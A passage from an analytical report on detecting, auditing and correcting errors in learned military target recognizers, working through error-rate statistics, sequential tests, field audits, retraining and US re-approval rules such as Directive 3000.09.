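Here *x* is the input and *θ* stands for all the model's internal numbers, often millions of them. Every input's score depends on *θ*, and retraining changes *θ*, so the old test results do not carry over.

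The contrast is less sharp in real equipment. A receiver divides its listening time among frequency bands, so an entry that makes it check one band more often could make it slower to notice a radar in another. Changes to hand-written software can have side effects too. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the year to September 2025, says testers filed 17 deficiency reports on one software version, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

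Lockheed Martin, the F-35's maker, has tried a learned emitter recognizer in flight. Australian Aviation's *Lockheed Martin tests new F-35 AI capabilities* (2026) describes the test, Project Overwatch at Nellis Air Force Base, in which a model resolved ambiguous identifications. Lockheed Martin claims that engineers then used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. If that is right, retraining need not be the slow step. The company's announcement gives no error rates and no evidence that the retrained model still recognized the emitters it knew before. Retraining is also only one part of the delay, and staff at a planned test presumably had a good idea of which emitters were switched on.

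In that test, the pilot saw the output of both the existing system and the new one, a company spokesperson said in TWZ's *AI is now helping the F-35 spot enemy air defenses*. This precaution would suit other recognizers too, because a disagreement between the two systems is a simple sign that something needs checking, and the older system remains available if the retrained model gets worse.

Errors are also harder to notice and confirm in images. The F-35 could flag the SA-20 because the signal did not match the aircraft's data. A learned vehicle recognizer without an "unknown" output would not flag an unfamiliar vehicle. If someone suspects that a signal was misidentified, analysts can compare its measurements, and other aircraft, ships or ground stations may have recorded the same radar. An image of a truck in dust usually comes from one camera at one moment, and by the next day the dust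 and the truck are gone.

A single good recording of a radar in an unlisted mode proves that the table is incomplete, but a single mislabelled truck is consistent with the error rate measured in testing.

But enemies are reducing the table's advantage. Breaking Defense noted in 2024 that modern radars can change frequency as fast as someone can write new software. Engineers could put wider ranges in the table, but wide entries overlap and produce more ambiguous identifications, the problem that Lockheed Martin's model is meant to solve. Aircraft that learn a new signal on their own would shorten the cycle further. Koslov said in 2024 that equipment able to decide and act at the front was still a few years away. A single aircraft also may not record an unfamiliar signal often enough to learn it.

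An army could copy the staffing and the messages immediately. In the invented dust example, the gunner's report would go to a centre with engineers on duty, who would warn every unit that day and then start work on the model. Their warning would be less exact than an Air Force one. After a laboratory test, an emitter specialist can state which radar, in which mode, the receiver will miss. The vehicle engineers would have a few images and no trials at different levels of visibility, so they could not say when the labels become unreliable. They would have to give a broad instruction, such as confirming every label by eye in any dust, which would sometimes slow crews down unnecessarily.

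Crews would still have to send the reports. DOT&E found that F-35 pilots have historically underreported in-flight resets of their mission systems, and that the aircraft's maintenance system could not log the resets automatically. If pilots leave out a fault that interrupts their own sensors, a gunner who has already spotted the friendly truck through his sight may see even less reason to file a report.

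## How many field errors justify changing a limit

A stated limit rests on an error rate, and each report of a wrong label describes only one event, so someone has to decide how many wrong labels are too many. The arithmetic is the same for rule-based and learned recognizers because it needs only counts of right and wrong labels. The research on automatic monitoring discussed here concerns learned models, none of which was in a weapon.

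### Four errors in forty

Suppose crews have used the hypothetical vehicle recognizer in dust for several weeks. Someone has established the vehicle's true identity in 40 engagements, and the recognizer made a false identification in 4 of them. The raw field rate of false identifications is 10%, five times the 2% measured in clear air.

Bad luck could produce this even if dust made no difference. If every engagement carried an independent 2% chance of error, the probability of exactly *k* errors in 40 would be

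*P*(*k*) = C(40, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(40−*k*)

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* engagements went wrong. This gives 44.6% for no errors, 36.4% for one, 14.5% for two and 3.7% for three. Only about 0.8% remains for four or more. The 0.8% is not the probability that the rate is still 2%. It says how often a 2% recognizer would do this badly.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2% came from only 4 errors in 200 trials, which are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%. If the true rate were 5%, four or more errors in 40 would occur 14% of the time.

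The calculation also assumes that the engagements are independent. If a recognizer misidentifies the same friendly truck with the same odd load four times in one afternoon, those misidentifications should count as one error. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how much this matters for car detectors that use lidar (laser ranging). They tested whether an accuracy target met in one condition, such as clear weather, also held in another, such as rain. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted every recorded frame as a separate trial, but only 5 did when they counted each continuous recording once.

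How strong the evidence from dust is also depends on why anyone looked at dust. In the earlier count of test combinations, weather, range and time of day alone make 60 conditions. If each had 40 known engagements and a true error rate of 2%, the chance that at least one would show four or more errors is about 39%. An engineer who searches the records for the worst condition will therefore often find a cluster that arose by chance. Dust is a more plausible cause than most conditions because it hides a vehicle's outline, and a physical reason of that kind should count for more than the cluster alone.

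### How far to trust the test data

The new estimate for dust depends on what the 200 clear-air trials are worth. A simple way to combine them with the field results starts from a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any data arrive. In the calculation, this prior acts like one extra error and one extra correct label. If *w* is the weight given to each test trial, the estimate is

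estimated rate = (1 + 4*w* + 4) / (2 + 200*w* + 40)

With full weight (*w* = 1), the estimate is 9/242, or about 3.7%. If each test trial counts one tenth because nobody tested in dust, the estimate is 5.4/62, or about 8.7%. Ignoring the test gives 11.9%, which is above the raw rate of 10% because the prior has more influence on a small sample.

These data cannot determine *w*, the weight of a clear-air trial relative to a dust trial. Suppose commanders would tolerate an error rate of up to 5% in dust. The estimated rate falls below 5% only if *w* is nearly one half or more, so two engineers with the same reports can honestly reach opposite conclusions. They could use dust's effect on the sensor to argue for a value of *w*, but a few dozen trials in real dust would resolve more of the disagreement.

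### An alarm that keeps running

The 0.8% is valid only if someone decided in advance to stop at 40 engagements and calculate. An engineer who recalculates after every report and acts on the first striking result will raise false alarms far more often than the figure implies. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) identifies the same fault in common methods for monitoring deployed models.

The sequential test, set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), is the classic method for data that arrive one at a time.

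The test compares two error rates, here 2% and 10%, by keeping a running score. A wrong label is five times as likely at 10% as at 2%, so it adds ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61 to the score. A correct label is slightly less likely at 10%, so it adds ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085. About 19 correct labels therefore offset one wrong label. If the risk of raising an alarm when the true rate is 2% and the risk of accepting 2% when the true rate is 10% are both set at 5%, the test raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and accepts 2% when it falls to −2.94.

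| Errors so far | Alarm if they occur within the first | Accept 2% at engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no alarm | 35 |
| 1 | no alarm | 55 |
| 2 | 5 engagements | 75 |
| 3 | 25 engagements | 95 |
| 4 | 45 engagements | 115 |

The four errors in 40 engagements trigger the test's alarm unless it has already accepted the 2% error rate. If the first 35 labels had all been correct, the test would have accepted that rate and stopped, missing four errors in the next five engagements.

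The result also depends on which two rates the test compares. If the true rate is 5%, the score barely tends to rise or fall, so the result is nearly random. An army that wants to detect a 5% rate has to compare 2% with a rate closer to 5%, which takes more data.

For continuous monitoring, engineers can use the cumulative-sum variant, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It uses the same additions but never lets the score fall below zero, and it never accepts:

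new score = max(0, old score + 1.61 for an error or − 0.085 for a correct label)

The floor stops a long good record from hiding a sudden change. Without it, 500 engagements at a 2% error rate would push the score to about −26. If the rate then rose to 10%, the alarm would take more than 300 further engagements to trigger.

A CUSUM left running will eventually raise a false alarm. With the threshold at 2.94, it raises an alarm after about 30 engagements on average if the true error rate is 10%, and a false alarm about once every 500 engagements if the rate is 2%. These counts include only engagements whose outcome someone has established. If the unit makes 20 identifications a day in dust and establishes the outcome of about one in ten, the alarm comes after about 15 days at a 10% error rate, and false alarms come about every eight months at 2%. A higher threshold would lengthen both times.

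Each condition needs its own score. If the recognizer made 960 identifications in clear air with a 2% error rate and 40 in dust with a 10% error rate, the pooled rate would be 2.3%, which would hide the problem in dust. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of machine-learning monitoring, lists failures confined to a subgroup among the common difficulties. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps a separate running score for each set of operating conditions. It watches software that screens text for harmful content, and its designers accepted a 30% risk of at least one false alarm over 19,000 items. Adding scores raises that risk, since ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

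### When errors and correct labels are not checked equally

All of this assumes that the 40 known engagements are a fair sample of those in dust, which is unlikely because investigators examine friendly losses but not burnt decoys.

Suppose a recognizer's true error rate is 5%, so that 1,000 engagements include 50 errors and 950 correct labels. If investigators verify 80% of the errors and 20% of the correct labels, they have 40 errors and 190 correct labels on file, an observed rate of about 17%. If they verify 10% of the errors and 50% of the correct labels for the same recognizer, they have 5 errors and 475 correct labels, an observed rate of about 1%.

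Only the ratio between the two verification rates matters:

observed odds of error = true odds × (share of errors verified / share of correct labels verified)

In the dust example, the 4 known errors and 36 known correct labels give odds of 1 to 9. If errors were four times as likely as correct labels to come to light, the true odds are 1 to 36, an error rate of 2.7%, and the recognizer does nearly as well in dust as in clear air. If errors were only one-fifth as likely to come to light, the true rate is about 36%. Unequal checking creates much more uncertainty than the small sample does. Collecting more reports through the same channels would not reduce the uncertainty from unequal checking, even with 40 errors in 400 known engagements.

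Engineers can't safely solve this problem by retraining the recognizer either. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of computer models kept in sync with physical systems, warns that adapting a model directly to incomplete feedback can introduce further error.

### Random audits

The remedy is to choose which labels to check before anyone knows or suspects whether they were correct. A unit might select one label in ten at random, then thoroughly investigate what each object was, using other sensors, position records or a visit to the site. Errors and correct labels then have the same chance of selection, and the ratio in the formula becomes one.

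A unit can combine crew overrides with a random audit to estimate the recognizer's error rate. Suppose the recognizer assigns 600 labels in a month and crews override 20. Analysts check all 20 and find 15 errors. They also check a random 58 of the other 580 and find one error. Each label in the random sample represents ten, so the estimate is 15 + 10 = 25 errors in 600, or 4.2%. Using only the overrides would have given 75%. The estimate is rough because the one error in the random sample accounts for ten of the 25, and a second would have raised the rate to 5.8%.

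In *ATLAS*, Fang, Chou and colleagues (2026) ran wildlife cameras at 18 salmon rivers for more than six months, using satellite links that needed too much power to send all the footage. Software sent biologists the clips it rated most relevant. It also reserved a small share of each upload for clips chosen at random or because the model was uncertain, so that the biologists saw some events the model had rated low. A vehicle with a poor radio link could similarly send only some of its images. Estimating an error rate requires keeping the random clips separate from the uncertain ones, because the model will make more errors on cases it is uncertain about than on average.

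The biologists' audit was also incomplete, because the cameras recorded a clip only when they detected activity. An audit of a target recognizer's labels would likewise miss every vehicle the sensor didn't detect.

In war, the main difficulty is establishing ground truth for the sampled labels. If analysts can resolve only 30 of the 58, and the unresolved ones lie in enemy-held ground, the checking is again unequal. The auditors should then report the unresolved share next to the rate, because the estimate would be far higher than 4.2% if all 28 unresolved labels were errors.

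### Monitoring without ground truth

Ground truth is slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to estimate a model's errors from its inputs and outputs alone. Data drift is the easiest signal, but Leest and colleagues note that some shifts are harmless and some failures produce no detectable shift.

Drift monitors also raise many false alarms on small samples. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports a trial of several common methods over 30 days in which nothing changed. One widely used index raised an alarm nearly every day when the daily batch was under 200 items. Another method rarely gave a false alarm but missed almost all of a strong real drift. The invented unit's daily batch would be only 20 identifications.

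A second signal is the model's own confidence. If its average confidence is 90%, it should be wrong about 10% of the time, provided that a given confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy in the field as in training. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, using radar data measured at sea off Yantai, China. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording of about 65 seconds, and ran each on the 70 other recordings, in which the waves and clutter differed. In the simplest task, telling a target from clutter, estimates based on confidence differed from the true error rate by 27 to 32 percentage points on average. The estimates were usually too optimistic, and they were least accurate when the detector was failing badly.

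Zang and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the mix of labels. If half the objects in training were targets and a detector now labels 80% of objects as targets, at least 30% of its labels must be wrong, assuming the real mix has not changed. Their method measures the distance between the detector's outputs and the training mix. It reduced the average estimation error to about 4 points, and a refined version reduced it to about 2. With five classes, the errors were 9.5 and 6.2 points.

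That assumption would fail on a battlefield. Suppose a recognizer trained on equal numbers of tanks and trucks is placed beside a road with 10 tanks and 1,000 trucks. Even if it labeled every vehicle correctly and with full confidence, the method would report an error rate of about 49%. The method is therefore better suited to a coastal radar with steady traffic than to an advancing army. It also cannot detect errors that cancel out, as when a recognizer mistakes equal numbers of tanks for trucks and trucks for tanks, a limit that Zang and colleagues acknowledge.

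A third signal is inconsistency in a model's answers. *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents* (Mousist, 2026) presents a monitor for a non-weapon model that describes thermal satellite images. The model estimated how much of each image consisted of water, clouds, ice or snow, land and two kinds of cloud shadow. Mousist asked it the same question in six wordings and measured how far the answers disagreed. A separate cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) for each attribute added up the disagreement over time, with the alarm threshold set for a 5% chance of any false alarm on clean images. In the experiment, an alarm switched off that attribute and left the others on. The monitor only flags a possible problem, and its user decides what to do.

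Mousist then degraded the images in five steps, once with vertical bands and once with blur. The table gives the average error in the estimated share of the image, in percentage points, at the start and at the strongest degradation.

| Attribute | Clean images | Strongest banding | Strongest blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 6.03 | 5.64 | 9.74, switched off |
| Clouds | 12.82 | 14.99 | 13.41, switched off |
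| Ice or snow | 2.68 | 20.31, switched off | 2.45, switched off |
| Land | 18.34 | 25.06, switched off | 19.85, switched off |
| Cloud shadow | 4.82 | 6.53, switched off | 5.32, switched off |
| Cloud shadow over water | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The monitor detected the worst failure, ice and snow under banding, at the second of the five steps. It missed the growing error for clouds under banding. Under blur, it switched off ice and snow at the first step, although the model's error on them ended slightly lower than before. Its alarms are reasons to check an output but a poor measure of how wrong it is. The test was also small, with 135 overlapping image patches from only 15 scenes.

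Switching off one output at a time would suit a vehicle recognizer, because it might still separate tanks from trucks in dust after it could no longer tell friendly carriers from enemy ones. But comparing the model's answers for disagreement cannot reveal an error that it makes consistently. If dust makes a friendly truck look like an enemy carrier from every angle, all the answers will agree.

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows mathematically that a monitor which keeps moving its threshold to hold false alarms steady will also adjust to a slow fault that resembles harmless drift. The fault then goes undetected while the alarm rate stays on target. A dry season that gets dustier week by week could go unnoticed in this way. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) describes a similar problem when the model adapts instead of the monitor. The model's own updates remove most of the rise in errors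 that an outside monitor needs to detect a change.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests running a system repeatedly on the same task, with the model and its settings held constant, to learn how much its behaviour normally varies. The proposal is for planning software, but a unit could apply it to recognizers by replaying a stored set of labelled dust images every week. This would reveal a failing camera or a faulty update, but not a new kind of enemy vehicle.

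### The cost of showing that a fix worked

Suppose engineers retrain the recognizer and want to claim an error rate below 1% in dust, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no error in *n* independent trials would be 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. The claim therefore needs 299 trials without an error, or 473 with one error. Patel and Jung calculate that a claim of less than 0.1% takes 2,995 error-free trials. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free trials needed is three divided by the claimed rate.

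A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the claimed limit, would get through 299 trials without an error only 22% of the time. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence that the fix did not work. A test planner who expects an error rate of 0.5% should schedule many more trials and allow for a few errors.

The trials also have to be independent, so 300 images of one truck in one dust storm do not count as 300 trials. Patel and Jung found that a public driving dataset with 150 validation scenes was too small to demonstrate a 1% limit once they counted scenes instead of frames. In combat, a hypothetical unit with two verified engagements a day would need five months to collect 300 trials.

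A recognizer can also meet a limit by leaving some vehicles unlabeled. In Patel and Jung's frame-by-frame analysis, detectors that kept wrong detections to 1% in a new condition did so by rejecting at least 71% of the correct ones. A claim about the error rate in dust should therefore include the share of vehicles the recognizer still labels.

Patel and Jung allow a verdict of "not determined" when the data show neither that the target is met nor that it is missed. They treat a condition with this verdict as unverified and ask for more recordings. Dust was already unverified for the invented recognizer before the first engagement.

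### One grave error or a rate

Some would change the limit after one serious error, such as a missile fired at a friendly aircraft, while others would wait until there are enough errors to estimate a rate.

The argument for waiting is that some errors are expected even at the accepted 2% rate, so a force that rewrote its limits after each one would never stop rewriting them. Crews who lose the recognizer also have to identify vehicles some other way, and people misidentify things too, as the F-15 pilots did over Iraq in 1994. The severity of an error is weak evidence of how often such errors occur, because whether a wrong label is fatal depends on whether the gunner looks through his sight.

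The number of extra errors made while waiting to change a limit can be estimated. If the true rate in dust is 10% and crews learn the truth about one engagement in ten, the CUSUM needs about 300 engagements to reach its 30 known outcomes. The recognizer would make about 30 errors in that time, 24 more than at 2%, and some may be fatal. This calculation assumes that the known outcomes are a fair sample of all engagements.

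Engineers can also learn more from a single error than a count suggests. If they can reproduce it, as with the Patriot's clock in 1991, they have found a mechanism and don't need a rate. Otherwise, how far it should change people's estimates depends on what they believed beforehand. A wrong label is five times as likely if the error rate is 10% as if it is 2%. After one error, someone who had thought there was a 20% chance that dust raised the rate from 2% to 10% should raise that chance to 56%, while someone who had started at 1% should still put it below 5%.

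Wald's test can represent both positions, because its two risks need not be equal. If commanders accept a false-alarm risk of up to 50% in return for only a 1% risk of missing a bad rate, the test raises an alarm at a single error in the first 11 engagements. The disagreement is therefore largely about how disruptive a false alarm would be. A one-day instruction to confirm labels by eye disrupts little, so one error in an untested condition is enough to justify it. Withdrawing the recognizer for months, or rewriting its manual, is much more disruptive and should wait for a rate based on a random audit, unless engineers have already found the cause.

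## Retraining the model and approving it again

Once engineers accept that a recognizer errs too often in some condition, they can narrow the stated limit or change the model. In the hypothetical dust example, they could tell crews not to rely on the labels in dust, or they could retrain the model until its labels are accurate enough in dust and then test it again.

Narrowing the stated limit is faster than retraining, and its effects are easier to predict because the recognizer still behaves as it did in the tests. Developers still tend to prefer a new model. A restriction makes their product less useful, and someone else has to write it into the manual, while retraining is work they know how to do and can usually charge for. American buying plans probably strengthen this preference. The Pentagon set up Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed its adoption of robotic weapons. MeriTalk's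 *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter from Owen West and Max Strasiser, who wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. A company whose recognizer carries a written warning about dust would presumably start at a disadvantage.

There is also a good military case for retraining, because where dust is normal, a ban on using the recognizer in dust amounts to taking it away. The sensible course is to restrict use on the day of the finding, retrain the model, and lift the restriction only after the new model has passed its tests in dust. The danger is that the promise of a new model becomes an excuse for not restricting use at all.

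### One turn of the cycle

Retraining begins with images from the field, and a poor selection can cause new errors. If crews send back only images in which the recognizer called a friendly truck an enemy carrier, every dusty image in the new training data may show a friendly truck. The model may then learn to treat dust as a sign of a friendly vehicle. It would stop making the reported error but start labelling enemy carriers in dusty scenes as friendly. To prevent this, the developers also need dusty images of enemy vehicles, which may have to come from a test range.

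Each image needs a label based on ground truth, which a gunner's override does not supply. When the developers then divide the images between training and testing, they should keep all images from the same event in the same set. A hundred frames of one truck in one storm look much alike, so a model trained on half of them can pass a test on the other half by recognizing that particular truck.

Developers can retrain from scratch on the old and new images together, or continue training the existing model on the new ones. Continuing is quicker, but a model trained further on only dusty images tends to get worse at what it could do before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix in plenty of old images, if the government or the contractor still has them. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, warn that a program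 can secure enough data and rights to field a recognizer yet lack the labels and documentation needed to retrain it later.

Next, testers look for new errors under the old conditions. They can do much of this by replaying stored recordings through both models. Suppose they replay 1,000 clear-air images, each of a different vehicle, and the old model gets 20 wrong and the new one 30. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size between two separate samples. But both models processed the same images, so testers can concentrate on those where one was right and the other wrong. Say the new model corrected 2 of the old errors and added 12 of its own. If the models were equally good, each of these 14 images would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the probability of 12 or more going against the new model would be

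[C(14, 12) + C(14, 13) + C(14, 14)] / 2^14 = 106 / 16,384 ≈ 0.6%

The new model is therefore probably worse in clear air. The testers should also look at the 12 images, because if they all show the same type of ambulance, the new model needs a limit that the old one did not. Replay covers only recorded conditions, so trials with vehicles and crews still have to follow. Proving an error rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without an error.

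An approved model rarely reaches all the vehicles at once. Suppose 180 of 300 vehicles have received version 5, while 120 at the front with poor radio links still run version 4. A safety message about dust is necessary for the 120 and perhaps overcautious for the 180. If headquarters cancels the message because version 5 has fixed the problem, the 120 crews lose a warning they still need. The message should name the version it applies to, crews should be able to see the version on their display, and someone should keep a list of which vehicle runs what. Air Force units already provide part of this information by confirming within 72 hours that they have loaded a new signature table. Units also need a way to go back to the previous version if the new one turns out worse.

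Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement in the American software-buying rules for a record that ties each release to its datasets, training settings and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Without one, a program office may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a software flaw, poisoned training data or a compromised model. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires software teams to keep a similar record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. It was written for AI coding tools, but a program manager could ask for the same record for a recognizer.

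### What retraining does to the old figures

An old test is weaker evidence about a retrained model than about the model that took it, and the weighting used earlier for clear-air trials can show how fast the evidence fades. Assume, purely for illustration, that each retraining halves the value of the original 200 trials, which produced 4 errors, and that nobody runs new ones. Starting again from a uniform prior, the highest error rate still plausible (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval) rises like this:

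| Retrainings since the test | Trials still counted | Highest plausible error rate in clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 25 | 14% |

The new model may well be better than the old one, since developers retrain to improve it. But the manual still lists 2%, and after three versions the test behind that figure can no longer rule out 10%.

Frequent releases make this worse. If developers release a model every week and the office that owns the manual takes 60 days to revise it, the manual describes a model eight or nine versions old. A test range that managed 50 independent trials a day would need six days to complete 300, almost as long as a weekly model stays in use. Field monitoring is also too slow, since the running error score described earlier took about 15 days to detect a 10% error rate in the invented unit. By then a newer model would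 have replaced the one with the problem and started with a clean record, without evidence that the problem was fixed.

Testers can recover much of the lost evidence by keeping a fixed set of recordings and replaying it through every version before release. They need to hide the individual results from the developers, because a developer who learns which images failed will train towards them, and scores on the set will gradually stop reflecting how the model performs on other images. Adding new recordings regularly helps. Engineers can also replay old field errors through each new version, so that a report about version 3 still helps them assess version 7. The manual should print the version and test date beside every limit, so that a crew can at least see when the limit is out of date.

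### How fast developers have updated learned recognizers

Most published figures for retraining speed come from the organisations that did the work. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, worked with the Navy on recognizers for underwater drones that look for mines. It reported that new software tools cut the time to update a model from about six months to a few days. The gain is plausible, because tools can automate much of the data handling and retraining, but it is little evidence of how quickly a model can be re-approved. A mine on the seabed is also an easier subject than a moving vehicle, because a diver or another drone can go back and look at it.

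Press reports from December 2017 quote Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the director of Project Maven, as saying that a recognizer for drone video had improved from about 60% to about 80% accuracy within roughly a week of deployment. Nobody published the test conditions. Because the retraining used a week of video from one region, the model may mostly have learned features specific to that region.

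Ukraine has the richest supply of field data. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, had gathered about two million hours of video from the feeds of more than 15,000 drone crews. Strike video is useful for labelling because the drone flies towards its target, so the last frames may show clearly what it was. It is less useful for vehicles that nobody attacked and for decoys that look real even from close up. Ukrainian developers say they update their software within days or weeks of hearing from units, but no independent measurement of these update times seems to be public.

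For all three, the delay that matters to a crew would run from the first wrong label to an approved model in the vehicle, and none of these figures covers that. Retraining can be very quick, with Lockheed Martin's claim of minutes for the F-35 as the extreme case. Testing and approval look slow by comparison, which is a reason to automate testing but a poor reason to skip it.

### Who judges whether a change is substantial

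The main American rule on re-approving a changed weapon is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under its rule on variants, described earlier, a modified autonomous weapon must go through both senior reviews again if, for example, its algorithms or targets differ substantially from those that officials approved. Three officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must agree each time.

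The directive does not name anyone to decide what counts as substantial, and it sets no numerical threshold. The military services submit weapons for review, so in practice the service that owns the weapon makes the first judgment. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a system needs senior approval, but only when a service asks, and a service that is sure its new model is a minor update has no reason to ask.

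The rule can be read to include or exclude a retrained model. Its developers can argue that the algorithm is unchanged, because the network has the same structure and task and only its internal numbers differ. A tester can reply that those numbers are the decision logic, so a new set is a new algorithm. The tester has the better argument about behaviour, but that reading would send every weekly update to three of the most senior officials in the Pentagon, and nobody would follow it. A workable rule would depend on what the change does. It might require a new review when the developers add a target class or a kind of terrain, or when replay shows more than a set number of new errors.

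The rule also applies to few weapons. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. If that is still true, no variant has an earlier approval to lose. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The invented vehicle recognizer only advises a gunner, so its weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Tan argues that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous is unclear for weapons that go after a "specific target group" chosen by an operator. In his example, an operator sends a drone swarm against one formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks, its recognizer is selecting targets, which the operator was supposed to do. Whether the weapon is semi-autonomous, and so whether it needs senior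 review, could depend on how the tanks moved.

### The review ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. In July Tan described the update as still pending. No revised text seems to have become public since, so outsiders can analyse only the 2023 wording. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it.

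The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to keep testing rigorous, two aims that conflict for a recognizer. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would bar a contractor from replacing a model without telling the government, although a program office can know about a change long before a crew does. The White House also asked for standard methods of testing and sustaining AI systems within 120 days. Officials were to review them before publication "where appropriate," so some may stay classified.

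In a letter to the Secretary a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that an update which weakened safeguards or disrupted reviews would risk friendly fire, and that adversaries might provoke such incidents so that the United States would lose access to allied bases. He asked how the new text would prevent fratricide caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations. He asked about more systems than the senior review covers, since it applies only to some autonomous weapons.

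Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the previous revision, was less worried. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said that officials had drafted the current text to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He is probably right about the incentive in general, since no commander wants a weapon that attacks friendly forces. The incentive is weaker for a retrained model, because the officer who signs for the update may sincerely believe that it only makes the weapon more reliable. The wording of the variant rule in the new text would settle much of this disagreement if people outside the department could read it.

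The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers the committee's approval. The reports would at least let outsiders compare the number of incidents with the number of new versions.

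### Faster approvals for counter-drone systems

The Pentagon's September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems bans repeat safety reviews when the "system, configuration and use case" are all the same, according to the release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A service can then repeat a review only by pointing to a material change that adds risk. How this applies to a retrained recognizer depends on what "configuration" means. If it includes the model version, the retrained recognizer is a different configuration and a service is free to review it again. If it means only the hardware and its connections, the service has to argue that the new model is a material change before it has done the tests that might show one.

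Approvers must also reuse existing documents when another service or agency has already cleared a component, a configuration or a test result, ExecutiveGov reports. This avoids a lot of needless repetition, but a test report for version 3 could also speed the approval of version 5 unless someone checks the version numbers. The rules encourage approval, since officials must treat delay as a risk in its own right, and an official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. That is reasonable when drones are attacking a base, but using an outdated test report may be the easiest way to meet the deadline, and the published summaries include no instruction to check for one.

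Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that the memorandum had been corrected. An approver now has to check which version they have.

### Monitoring after fielding

Directive 3000.09's testing and monitoring rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, and therefore to the invented vehicle recognizer. After a weapon's first operational test, the services must collect data as the Pentagon's test office directs and test further changes to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. They must also watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for more testing. NOTUS overstates the directive's limits when it reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

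The detailed requirements suit conventional software better than retrained models. Testers must look for new "operating states", or values that describe the system's status, and test each one. A weapon that gains a new automatic firing mode has a new operating state, but a retrained recognizer may keep the same modes and only label some trucks differently. The directive also calls for testers to identify "other relevant changes", which would include the labels if testers read the phrase that way.

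Before an autonomous weapon that goes to senior review is fielded, the officials must verify that someone is monitoring changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way units use the system. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. The Department of Defense does not define "in time". If it set a limit in days, measured from the first report of a problem to the update of the last vehicle, testers could fail a system that can be retrained in minutes but takes months to update across the fleet.

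Britain and NATO have adopted similar principles. The British Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI, in November 2024. It treats assurance as a task that lasts for an AI system's whole life and makes named senior officers responsible for it. NATO's principles for responsible AI, agreed in 2021, call for testing and assurance across the life cycle. Neither document seems to set a threshold at which a force must retrain a model or withdraw it.

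### The missing triggers

Lugo and Davis, at Purdue University, looked for such thresholds in the American rules. They devised a hypothetical program called Targeting AI, which combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence and recommends targets to a human operator at the front. They then worked through the planning documents it would need under the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's standard route for buying software. As a control, they did the same for an ordinary flight-planning program with no learned component. For each of five concerns, they rated the official guidance as explicit, partial or absent.

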